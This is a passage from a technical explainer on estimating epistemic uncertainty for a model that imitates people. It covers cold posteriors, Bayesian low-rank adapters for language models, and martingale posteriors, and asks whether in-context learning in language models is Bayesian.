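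The table gives the percentage of photographs each method classified correctly, with every posterior method at T = 1. The last column gives the results for the same test photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions added.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
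| Cheaper sampler (noisy training steps) | 89.3 | 78.8 |

On ordinary photographs, the posterior at T = 1 beat both the single network and the ensemble. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss of the temperatures tried. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence for a general cold posterior effect.

The single networks in the two studies are not comparable, though. The one that reached 92.2% trained on 50,000 photographs with data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops them, while the one that reached 83.4% trained on 40,960 without it. The more exact posterior did better than the second network but worse than the first. Nobody can prove that such a sampler has covered the whole posterior, although separate runs gave similar predictions on most test photographs.

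On corrupted photographs, the method that approximated the posterior most closely was the least accurate of the methods compared. Lowering the temperature T seems to help with corrupted inputs. In a smaller test on handwritten digits with added noise, lowering T to 0.001 brought the posterior's accuracy close to that of an ordinary network. An imitator therefore can't assume that a better approximation to the posterior will help it perform better in unfamiliar situations.

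### Why cooling might help

The most direct evidence points to data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, using two ways of normalising the network's activations.

| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Log-loss at T = 1 | Log-loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
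| On | Filter response | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Off | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Off | Filter response | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not. A possible reason is that the network trains on many versions of each photograph, while the posterior counts the photograph only once. If those versions carried as much information as five separate photographs, T = 0.2 would correct the count. However, Wenzel and colleagues had also analysed augmentation, and their theory suggests that each photograph should still be counted once.

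They had also tried the photographs without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy peaked at 87.8% at T = 0.019, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, and the log-losses were practically equal. They called this slightly inconclusive and put more weight on the film reviews, which involved no augmentation and still showed the effect. But when Izmailov and colleagues ran the film-review code with its default settings, accuracy at T = 1 was 85.5% instead of the 81% originally reported, so that part of the evidence seems to depend on the sampler's settings.

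Augmentation isn't the only possible cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) shows that each of the three factors in its title can produce the effect on its own. Curation means selecting examples whose labels are clear. Suppose a photograph enters a dataset only when three people independently call it a cat. If each person says "cat" with probability p, all three agree on it with probability p³. The single recorded label then carries the evidence of three, and T = 1/3 would weight it correctly. Aitchison proposed curation as an explanation, but *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that he also showed it accounts for only part of the effect.

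Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. Each network they drew at random from the prior favoured the same few labels regardless of the photograph. But none of the prior variances they tried removed the effect, which grew stronger in deeper and wider networks. Izmailov and colleagues found that performance at T = 1 varied little over a wide range of prior scales. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) cites later cases in which a different prior reduced the effect and others in which the effect persisted.

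Another proposed explanation is that the standard model overestimates label noise. Suppose an imitator starts with a uniform prior over the probability of A and is then trained on a single A. Its predicted probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.67 at T = 1, or to 0.92 at T = 0.1. If people always give the same answer, the colder prediction is closer to the truth. This example shows that the mechanism could produce the effect, but not how much of the effect on CIFAR-10 it explains. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) considers a different remedy, a prior that favours confident networks.

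Wenzel and colleagues thought the likelihood was probably not the cause, because the same likelihood works well in ordinary training. That argument seems weak, because ordinary training searches for a single network with low energy, and dividing the energy by T doesn't change which network has the lowest. The success of ordinary training therefore can't show whether the posterior gives each example the right amount of weight.

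*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* argues, from theory and experiments, that the cold posterior effect always implies underfitting, so a posterior that fits the data well enough gains nothing from cooling. Izmailov and colleagues' samples are consistent with this, since their individual networks had a higher training loss than ordinary ones and predicted well only when averaged. The cause of the underfitting still needs explaining, though. Curation, augmentation and a poor prior could all lead to it by leaving the data with too little influence.

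For a model that imitates people, the reason a colder posterior helps matters more than the improvement itself. Labels that three people agreed on deserve extra weight, but a single choice by a demonstrator who varies on purpose does not. If the person in the one-observation example chooses at random, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.059 nats for the prediction of 0.67 and ten times that for the colder prediction of 0.92.

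### Cooling and the epistemic share

Cooling also changes the estimated split between the two kinds of uncertainty, even though the data stay the same. In the one-observation example, the mutual information is 0.137 nats at T = 1, which is 21% of the total uncertainty. At T = 0.1 it is 0.035 nats, or 12%. With more data, the mutual information falls roughly in proportion to T, and near T = 0 only one network is left, so the mutual information is close to zero. A developer who picks the temperature with the best accuracy therefore also changes the imitator's estimated epistemic uncertainty.

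The split can be unreliable even with T left at 1. Izmailov and colleagues found photographs on which some sampled networks were nearly certain of the right label and others nearly certain of a wrong one, while the average was well calibrated. Measured by mutual information, almost all of that uncertainty is epistemic. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favours confident networks, and that the training data don't counteract this because a flexible network can fit them anyway. If so, the epistemic share partly reflects the prior, and a calibration check on the average would not reveal this.

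### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with Monte Carlo dropout, while varying network size and the number of training images. When data were scarce, ensembles of larger networks disagreed less than ensembles of smaller ones. One would expect the opposite, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

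On handwritten digits, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on little data had low mutual information exactly where Fellaji and Pennerath expected a peak, which is the "hole" in their title. Similarly, when an ensemble of standard image classifiers had fewer than about a thousand training images, its mutual information rose as data were added and was no higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

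Poor accuracy does not explain the hole, because the larger networks were more accurate than the smaller ones on the same data. Fellaji and Pennerath found the practical damage when they used mutual information to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. Large networks trained on little data did worse than chance, as did small networks trained on a lot, while large networks trained on a lot did well. An imitator built on a large network may be in the same position as the large networks trained on little data whenever it starts to learn from a new person.

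Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible mechanism. Suppose half of all trained networks predict (1, 0) for some input and half predict (0, 1). An ensemble of single networks has a mutual information of 0.693 nats. Now let each member be the average of 100 networks. Every member predicts close to (0.5, 0.5), and the mutual information drops to about 0.005 nats. The disagreement still exists, but it is inside the members:

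disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, the first term on the right goes to zero, leaving only the second. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the classifiers were put into larger groups, the mutual information between groups collapsed on photographs of house numbers, and detection of those photographs slowly got worse.

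Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many units. Two wide networks would then agree for the same reason that two large groups do. In his experiments on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Splitting large networks into sub-networks recovered some of the lost disagreement, including in modern image classifiers. He notes that other explanations could account for these patterns, and calls the link to the theory of infinitely wide networks speculative. He also cites Fellaji and Pennerath's results as evidence of the collapse.

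Uncertainty estimates can collapse in size and still rank inputs well. When Kirsch used his digit classifiers to detect pictures of clothing, wider networks did slightly better, even though the average gap in uncertainty between digits and clothing had shrunk. But an imitator that asks for help when mutual information exceeds a fixed threshold could stop asking after a move to a larger network, so its developer would have to reset the threshold.

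### Remedies and what they assume

The obvious remedy is to add better models. Suppose the imitator also considers models with separate probabilities for work and home, and initially gives the two kinds of model equal weight. If the person picks A in nine of ten choices at work and one of ten at home, the posterior favours separate probabilities by 321 to 1. This works only because someone thought to include the place. A larger network makes such omissions less likely, since it can find patterns nobody listed, but ensembles of larger networks may also disagree less about whatever they still get wrong.

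Generalised Bayesian updating keeps the same models but changes how much weight the data get. Wenzel and colleagues mention SafeBayes and fractional posteriors, which statisticians developed partly for misspecified models. These methods use temperatures above 1, so the posterior narrows more slowly, whereas deep learning researchers have mostly used temperatures below 1. In the example of work and home, T = 100 makes the 10,000 choices count as 100 and widens the standard deviation to 0.05. Even an infinite temperature, which ignores the data completely, widens it only to 0.29, less than the actual error of 0.4. A single temperature also widens the posterior for every input, including those the model predicts well.

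Choosing the temperature is also hard. The log-loss on single choices is the same at every temperature, because the imitator always predicts 50%. The joint log-loss on two choices made in the same place falls from 1.386 nats at T = 1 to 1.223 at an infinite temperature, so minimizing it would mean discarding everything the imitator has learned. Wenzel and colleagues also describe posteriors proposed by Masegosa, which reward diversity among the models and can predict better than the ordinary posterior under misspecification. These posteriors can't help here, because any mixture of models that ignore the place makes the same prediction in both places.

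Held-out checks compare the predictions with responses the imitator didn't train on. Across all new choices, A comes up half the time, as predicted, so the imitator passes. Across 100 new choices made at work, A comes up about 90 times, while the posterior predicts 50, give or take 5. The check depends on the developer knowing which groups to compare, having enough responses in each, and using the imitator on similar inputs. Paired answers to the same input would reveal the squared error, 0.16 here, without the groups being specified.

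## Approximate posteriors for fine-tuned language models

Izmailov and colleagues needed 512 processors to sample posteriors for image classifiers. Language models have billions of weights, and *C-LoRA* (2025) describes a full Bayesian treatment of them as computationally prohibitive. Many researchers therefore keep the original weights fixed and approximate a posterior over the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds. The developer of an imitator could fine-tune a language model on the demonstrator's answers this way and treat the spread of the posterior as epistemic uncertainty.

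### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, which together form an adapter:

layer output = W₀a + BAa

Here a is the layer's input. Suppose W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so fine-tuning changes only 65,536 weights. A typical set of adapters for Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, has about 6 million weights.

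The covariance matrix of a Gaussian posterior has an entry for every pair of weights. Restricting the posterior to the adapters makes this matrix about a million times smaller but still leaves 36 trillion entries, so further approximations are necessary.

### The Laplace approximation

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes an adapter in the usual way and then estimates how far its weights could move before they fit the data noticeably worse. Let L(θ) be the log of the likelihood times the prior, and θ̂ the trained weights, where L is highest. The slope of L is zero there, so a second-order expansion leaves:

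L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂ with the sign reversed. Exponentiating both sides gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with precision λ (variance 1/λ), then H = F + λI, where F is the curvature due to the data. Yang and colleagues estimate F with the Fisher information, which they calculate from gradients of the model's log-probabilities. Unlike the raw second derivatives, the Fisher information never gives a negative curvature.

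Suppose an imitator has one trainable weight θ. Its score for A minus its score for B is θx, where the frozen layers compute the feature x. A person makes ten choices, all with x = 1, and picks A five times. With λ = 1, the posterior peaks at θ̂ = 0, which gives a 50/50 prediction. Each choice adds p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the curvature, so H = 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. The variance of θ is 1/3.5 = 0.286 and its standard deviation is 0.53. The probability of A is 37% when θ is one standard deviation below the peak and 63% when it is one above.

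After 1,000 evenly split choices, H = 251 and the same range runs from 48% to 52%. The prediction is 50/50 in both cases, but the spread narrows as the imitator learns that the choices are random. In this simple case, the Laplace approximation separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

### From curvature to predictions

A weight connects one input of a layer to one output. Kronecker-factored curvature approximates the curvature between two weights as the product of two numbers, one for how their inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at their outputs vary together. Matrix A in the example above has 32,768 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 1.1 billion entries, while the two tables of factors have 16.8 million in total. That is still as many entries as W₀ has, so Yang and colleagues store a compressed version of the larger table. They ignore correlations between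 layers, but they found that also ignoring correlations within a layer made the improvements inconsistent.

To make a prediction, they approximate the model's scores as a linear function of the weights near θ̂:

score(x, θ) ≈ score(x, θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂)

J contains the derivative of each score with respect to each weight. The scores then follow a Gaussian with covariance J H⁻¹ Jᵀ. Yang and colleagues draw scores from this Gaussian, convert them to probabilities and average the results. In the one-weight example, J equals x, so after ten choices the score variance is 9 × 0.286 = 2.57 for an input with x = 3 and zero for an input with x = 0, however unfamiliar that input is.

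The prior precision λ matters most where data are scarce. Before any choices are observed, the standard deviation of θ is 1 if λ = 1 and 10 if λ = 0.01. Yang and colleagues choose λ either by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior, or by minimising log-loss on held-out data.

Neither method is guaranteed to give a sensible spread. In the ten-choice example, the evidence is proportional to √(λ / (λ + 2.5)), which keeps rising with λ, so maximising it would shrink the posterior to a single point. Held-out log-loss can't determine λ here either, just as it couldn't determine the scale of an epinet's prior. Real adapters have many more weights and less symmetrical data, which usually provide more information for setting λ by these criteria.

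### Variational adapters, ensembles and added noise

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn the spread during fine-tuning instead of estimating it afterwards. Each entry of A has its own Gaussian, with a trainable mean and standard deviation, while B has ordinary weights. B starts at zero, and adding noise to both matrices would make early training unstable. Training minimises:

average loss over sampled A + KL(distribution of A || prior)

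The KL term penalises the distribution of A for moving away from the prior. Wang and colleagues also reweight this term, and reweighting, like tempering, can change the spread of the distribution without new data. For each prediction, they average over ten samples of A.

Adapter ensembles need no new training method. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that many adapters can share one copy of the base model, and report consistent gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) uses such ensembles with Mistral 7B to track uncertainty on multiple-choice questions during fine-tuning.

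In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add random noise to an already trained adapter. They search for the largest noise that keeps the loss within a set tolerance, usually 0.3% of its original value.

Most of these methods were tested on the same six tasks: two sets of fill-in-the-blank sentences (Winogrande), three sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA) and one set of yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). The table shows results on ARC-Easy before and after each method. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, across groups of answers with similar confidence.

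| Method | Base model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 84.7 → 85.1 | 13.4 → 5.4 | 1.26 → 0.49 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | Llama 2 7B | 84.7 → 85.8 | 13.4 → 9.9 | 1.26 → 0.83 |
| BLoB | Llama 2 7B | 85.7 → 85.6 | 13.1 → 3.6 | 1.17 → 0.40 |
| Training-free noise, added to BLoB's mean weights | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 → 91.8 | 4.9 → 2.4 | 0.29 → 0.23 |

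The pattern was similar on the other tasks, with little change in accuracy and much less overconfidence. Laplace-LoRA helped most on the smaller Winogrande set, where calibration error fell from 31.2% to 2.1% and log-loss from 3.15 to 0.60. Log-loss barely changed on BoolQ.

The ranking of Laplace-LoRA and BLoB depends on the implementation. When Wang and colleagues reran Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Easy, its calibration error was 33.3%, about six times the original figure. Much of BLoB's improvement comes from training with noise rather than from the posterior's spread. On ARC-Easy, its mean weights alone lowered the log-loss from 1.17 to 0.56, and averaging over ten samples lowered it to 0.40.

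Training-free noise has a different problem as a measure of ignorance, because with a fixed tolerance it need not shrink as data accumulate. In the one-weight example, a tolerance of 0.3% allows noise with a standard deviation of 0.13 whether the imitator has seen ten evenly split choices or 10,000, while the Laplace approximation's standard deviation falls from 0.53 to 0.02. Shi and colleagues prove that their search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference for some tolerance, but a fixed tolerance doesn't tighten with more data. Their proof also centres the prior on the trained weights, so the prior already depends on the data.

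### Later methods and a common benchmark

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that BLoB needs 1.4 times as many trainable parameters as an ordinary adapter. Its alternative, ScalaBL, puts a Gaussian on only r numbers per adapted matrix, where r is the adapter's rank, and inserts these numbers between the adapter's matrices B and A. *C-LoRA* instead makes the adapter's uncertainty depend on the input.

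*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods using the same code. The table shows the results on ARC-Easy with Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model tested. Temperature scaling, which rescales an ordinary adapter's scores by a single number, is a non-Bayesian baseline.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
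| Ordinary adapter | 80.7 | 16.8 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7 | 4.4 | 0.58 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.6 | 16.3 | 1.40 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 81.7 | 11.8 | 1.04 |
| Training-free noise | 80.7 | 8.8 | 0.79 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 80.9 | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| ScalaBL | 81.8 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| BLoB | 82.6 | 3.3 | 0.48 |

Temperature scaling achieves most of the improvement, although it needs held-out data to choose the temperature. Yang and colleagues had found much the same in their experiments with held-out data, where log-loss on ARC-Easy was 0.43 for temperature scaling and 0.41 for Laplace-LoRA. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that developers who mainly want calibrated answers are probably better off with temperature scaling.

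They also argue that models have little to learn from fine-tuning on some of the usual tasks. In one of their tests on ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On Winogrande, where there was more to learn, they varied the training set from 160 to 10,234 examples. The Bayesian methods had better calibration and log-loss than ordinary adapters when there were few examples, but the differences nearly disappeared as the training set grew.

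*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest improvements on bigger models. The method generates A and B from small random matrices whose distribution can be more flexible than a Gaussian. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and tasks that included common-sense questions, mathematics and ordinary text, calibration error fell by up to 84% and log-loss by up to 76%. Accuracy was competitive, and training used about 1.2 times the usual resources. But Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence by moving some of each label's weight to the other options. If the baselines were trained without it, part of the improvement may come from the smoothing.

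In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) make the noise depend on the input and report better accuracy than ordinary LoRA on language and vision tasks. When they predicted an electronic property of porous crystals, the band gap, their uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors better than an adapter ensemble's estimates did. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) proposes another variant, DALorRA, and compares it with Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, training-free noise and *C-LoRA*.

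### Better calibration without a reliable split

Averaging over a posterior can correct overconfidence without identifying its source. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores option A 4 points higher than option B, giving A a probability of 98%. If the posterior standard deviation of this difference is 3, averaging lowers the probability to about 87%. Dividing the original difference by 2.1 also gives 87%, with the same calibration and log-loss. However, about 0.18 of the 0.38 nats of uncertainty under the posterior comes from ignorance, as measured by mutual information, whereas none does in the rescaled network. The rescaled network is right if the person picks A 87% of the time, while the posterior is closer to the truth if 87% of people in this position always pick A and the rest always pick B.

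Tests on unfamiliar inputs are slightly more informative. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about medical scans, then added heavy noise to the test images. On the questions they got wrong, ordinary adapters remained confident, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and training-free noise gave predictions with much higher entropy. However, temperature scaling did too, and entropy mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

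In the test closest to an imitator's problem, Samplawski and colleagues used each model's uncertainty to choose its training examples. Each example was a plot, and the model had to identify which of four formulas had produced it. Training started with ten examples, and each round added the ten with the highest mutual information, or the highest entropy for the non-Bayesian methods. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower log-loss than the non-Bayesian ones, and ScalaBL did especially well. This shows that a posterior over adapters can be useful when data are scarce. However, the methods differed in how they trained as well as in how they chose examples, so the result doesn't isolate the value of mutual information. Every plot also had one right answer, so the test didn't include random answers, which can keep entropy high even when the model has nothing left to learn.

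None of these experiments used inputs where researchers knew how much people's answers varied. Ordinary text comes closest, but it usually has only one continuation per passage. A direct test would be to fine-tune an adapter on people's answers and check the posterior's variance against paired answers to new questions. Good calibration on science questions does not show that adapters would outperform the ensembles and epinets in Johnson and colleagues' test on photographs.

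### What the frozen weights leave out

A posterior over an adapter treats everything the base model learned as certain. With BLoB and a rank of 8, a layer with 4,096 outputs can vary in only 8 directions because every sampled change passes through B. The variance in the other 4,088 directions is zero. Shi and colleagues prove the same for training-free noise. Laplace-LoRA also varies B, which allows changes in more directions, but it still treats W₀ as known.

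The posterior can therefore miss epistemic uncertainty that comes from the base model, as with an epinet on frozen features. Suppose a person always picks the older of two restaurants, and the frozen layers compute a feature x that is 1 if restaurant A is older, −1 if B is older, and 0 if the base model has no information about which is older. In an unfamiliar town, x is 0, so every sampled θ gives a 50/50 prediction, however well the imitator has learned θ in familiar towns. The mutual information between θ and the choice is then zero, even though looking up the restaurants' ages would make the choice predictable.

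Yang and colleagues defend the focus on fine-tuning partly by arguing that large pretrained models already seem reasonably well calibrated. But the restaurant imitator could also be calibrated if A is the older restaurant in half of the unfamiliar towns. An ensemble of adapters on the same base model would lack the same information, but adapters on different base models could reveal the gap if at least one of those models had learned the restaurants' ages.

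## Simulating future data with an autoregressive model

A posterior over weights treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the network. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) instead traces it to data not yet seen. If a model imitating a person had a record of every choice the person would ever make, it could count how often they pick A and would have no epistemic uncertainty about that share. In practice, it has only the start of the record. An autoregressive model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, can simulate the rest many times from its own predictions. If the share differs between the completed records, the model has not yet learned it.

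Fong and colleagues call the procedure predictive resampling:

1. Give the model the responses observed so far.
2. Compute its probabilities for the next response.
3. Draw a response from those probabilities and append it to the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the quantity of interest, such as the share of A, has almost stopped changing.
5. Compute the quantity from the completed data and store it.
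6. Go back to the observed responses and start a new run.

After a few hundred runs, the distribution of the stored values is the martingale posterior, and its spread measures the epistemic uncertainty about the quantity. If the model's predictions are those of an exact Bayesian learner, a theorem by Doob implies that this distribution is the learner's ordinary posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrated this with ten measurements of an unknown average, simulating 1,000 further measurements in each run. The final estimates closely matched the posterior calculated by formula. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) describes later extensions of the method to quantile regression, time series and mixture models.

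### Two learners that predict 50%

Two learners predict the flips of a coin they have not yet seen land. The counting learner adds one imagined head and one imagined tail to the flips it has seen, and its probability of heads is the share of heads in that total. The fair-coin learner assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair, so its probability of heads stays at 0.5.

Each toss the counting learner simulates makes the same result more likely on the next toss. If the first is a head, for example, its probability of heads rises to 2/3. Each run eventually settles at some frequency of heads, with every frequency between 0 and 1 equally likely, whereas the fair-coin learner's runs all approach 0.5. If the head and tail that the counting learner starts with were real observations, its simulation would be the Bayesian bootstrap, which Fong and colleagues treat as the simplest case of their method.

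| Simulated tosses per run | Standard deviation of the share of heads, counting learner | Same, fair-coin learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| 1,000 | 0.289 | 0.016 |
| No limit | 0.289 | 0 |

A single simulated toss can't distinguish the learners. Longer runs can, because the randomness of individual tosses averages out:

variance of the share = variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / N

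Here p is the frequency that a run would approach if it continued forever, and N is the number of simulated tosses. The variance of p is epistemic, and the other term is aleatoric noise that shrinks as N grows. One can also treat the final predictions of many long runs as an ensemble, whose mutual information is 0.193 nats for the counting learner and zero for the fair-coin learner.

In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps with decisions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences. One task was to choose which inputs to label, when some had noisier labels than others. Measuring uncertainty by simulating several steps ahead required nearly ten times fewer labels than using the uncertainty of the next prediction alone. In a choice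 between two slot machines, simulation reduced the lost reward by up to 60%. The conditions were favourable because the transformers had trained on data from the same random process that generated the tests.

### Exchangeability and the martingale condition

Simulated data can be misleading if a model's successive predictions don't fit together. A model is exchangeable if it gives a sequence of responses the same probability in every order, which is the condition in de Finetti's theorem. It satisfies the martingale condition if simulating another response leaves its prediction unchanged on average:

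average of the next prediction, over the model's own samples = current prediction

The counting learner satisfies this condition because its prediction moves from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, and the average of those is 1/2.

The martingale condition guarantees that the predictions converge in each run and that their final values average to the starting prediction across runs, so simulation adds spread but no bias. Exchangeability is strictly stronger, and *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that it makes the martingale posterior coincide with a standard Bayesian posterior. Fong and colleagues require only the martingale condition because it lets them use prediction rules with no explicit prior.

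To see what a violation does, suppose a model starts by giving heads a 50% probability, then raises that probability after every simulated toss by a thousandth of its remaining distance to 1. Each change is too small to notice, but after 1,000 tosses the probability reaches 82% in every run. Because all the runs end at the same probability, the model appears certain that the coin is biased.

The martingale condition alone does not make the spread meaningful. For example, a learner that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest toss, and so gives recent tosses more weight than old ones, satisfies the condition exactly because its upward and downward moves cancel on average. But its predictions keep reacting to new tosses until they reach 0 or 1, so every run ends at "always heads" or "always tails", even if the learner has already seen 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. It would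 therefore classify nearly all its uncertainty as epistemic, and an imitator built on it would keep asking indefinitely.

Exchangeability doesn't make a model accurate either. The imitator that ignored whether a person was at work or at home could be exchangeable, and its runs would still all end near 50% after 10,000 choices. Some demonstrators also make choices that are not exchangeable. The order of the travel agent's choices matters because she never sends a client to the same kind of restaurant twice in a row, so a good imitation of her should fail the test.

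### Tests on language models

Language models can learn from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, and several researchers have argued that this in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. If so, a developer could put a person's past choices in the prompt, let the model continue the list, and estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty from the continuations. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models meet the conditions necessary for their in-context learning to be Bayesian.

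The experiments used three kinds of artificial data: tosses of coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time; numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1; and short patient records showing whether each patient has a fever and a disease. The prompt described the observations as independent and drawn from the same source. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. For the coins and the numbers, each model was given 20, 50 or 100 observations and generated 200 continuations, each either half or twice as long as the sequence it was given.

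Falck and colleagues calculated three statistics from the continuations:

- **Drift** is the average of the first half of a run minus the average of the second half. If heads come up 50% of the time and then 60%, the drift is −0.1.
- **Short-range dependence** compares how strongly one simulated value is related to the next value and to a value several steps later.
- **Spread** is the width of the middle half of the estimates from different runs.

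Under the martingale condition, drift and short-range dependence should average zero. The spread should shrink at a known rate as the prompt includes more observations. This last check matters because the learner that overweights recent tosses would pass the other two. Falck and colleagues ran the same simulations with an exact Bayesian model and counted drift or dependence outside its 95% range as a violation.

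With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 simulated ones, most models stayed within the range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations became more common with 100 simulated tosses. On the numbers with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even in short runs. GPT-3.5 instead simulated numbers with too low a variance (0.71), since a Bayesian model that knows the true variance is 1 can never predict a variance below 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

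For a fair coin, all the models roughly passed the short-run checks, but the spread was often wrong. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few examples. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the worst results overall. They were also the only models trained to follow instructions, which may have made their predictions less coherent. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar sequences helped, but the model still failed some checks.

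Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They call the drift "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its predictions based on data it generated itself. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the tasks, such as predicting coin flips, were deliberately simple, and models that fail at them are unlikely to make consistent predictions about people.

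### Errors in long runs

Falck and colleagues kept most runs short because small errors accumulate. If a model has a probability q of going wrong at each step, the probability that it goes wrong at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. If q is 1%, this is 22% for 25 steps, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. An early mistake also stays in the context and affects everything after it. When Llama 2 and Mistral extended a sequence of 100 coin tosses by another 1,000, they drifted steadily towards heads.

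Short runs have the opposite problem, because they contain too much aleatoric noise. Suppose a Bayesian model has seen 50 heads and 50 tails and simulates 50 more tosses. The share of heads among the simulated tosses has a variance of 0.0074 across runs, but only 0.0024 of that is epistemic, and the rest comes from the randomness of the tosses.

For an exchangeable model, two simulated responses are in principle enough to estimate the epistemic variance. Falck and colleagues point out that it can be calculated from the relationship between the two responses, as with Johnson and colleagues' pairs of human answers. This avoids long simulations but requires very precise predictions. For example, after 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head should raise the predicted probability of heads from 50% to 50.5%. If the model raised it to 51.5% instead, the estimated variance would be about three times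 too large.

### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but dispute how much this matters. A model can give slightly different predictions for different orders of the same examples and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian model. They measure the cost in log-loss:

average extra loss for one order = extra loss of the prediction averaged over orders + cost of using only one order

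Given 256 examples, Qwen2.5 7B had a loss 0.014 nats per prediction higher than the Bayesian model's on sequences with two possible outcomes, and 0.027 nats higher on sequences with four. The gap was about half as large for the 14-billion-parameter version. With few examples, the models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the prompt. The models kept some probability for outcomes that had not yet occurred, whereas raw frequencies give them none.

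Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to the signals that mark each token's position in a transformer's input. When they trained small transformers on coin tosses without these signals, the order of the tosses made no measurable difference. A model of ordinary text, however, needs information about word order.

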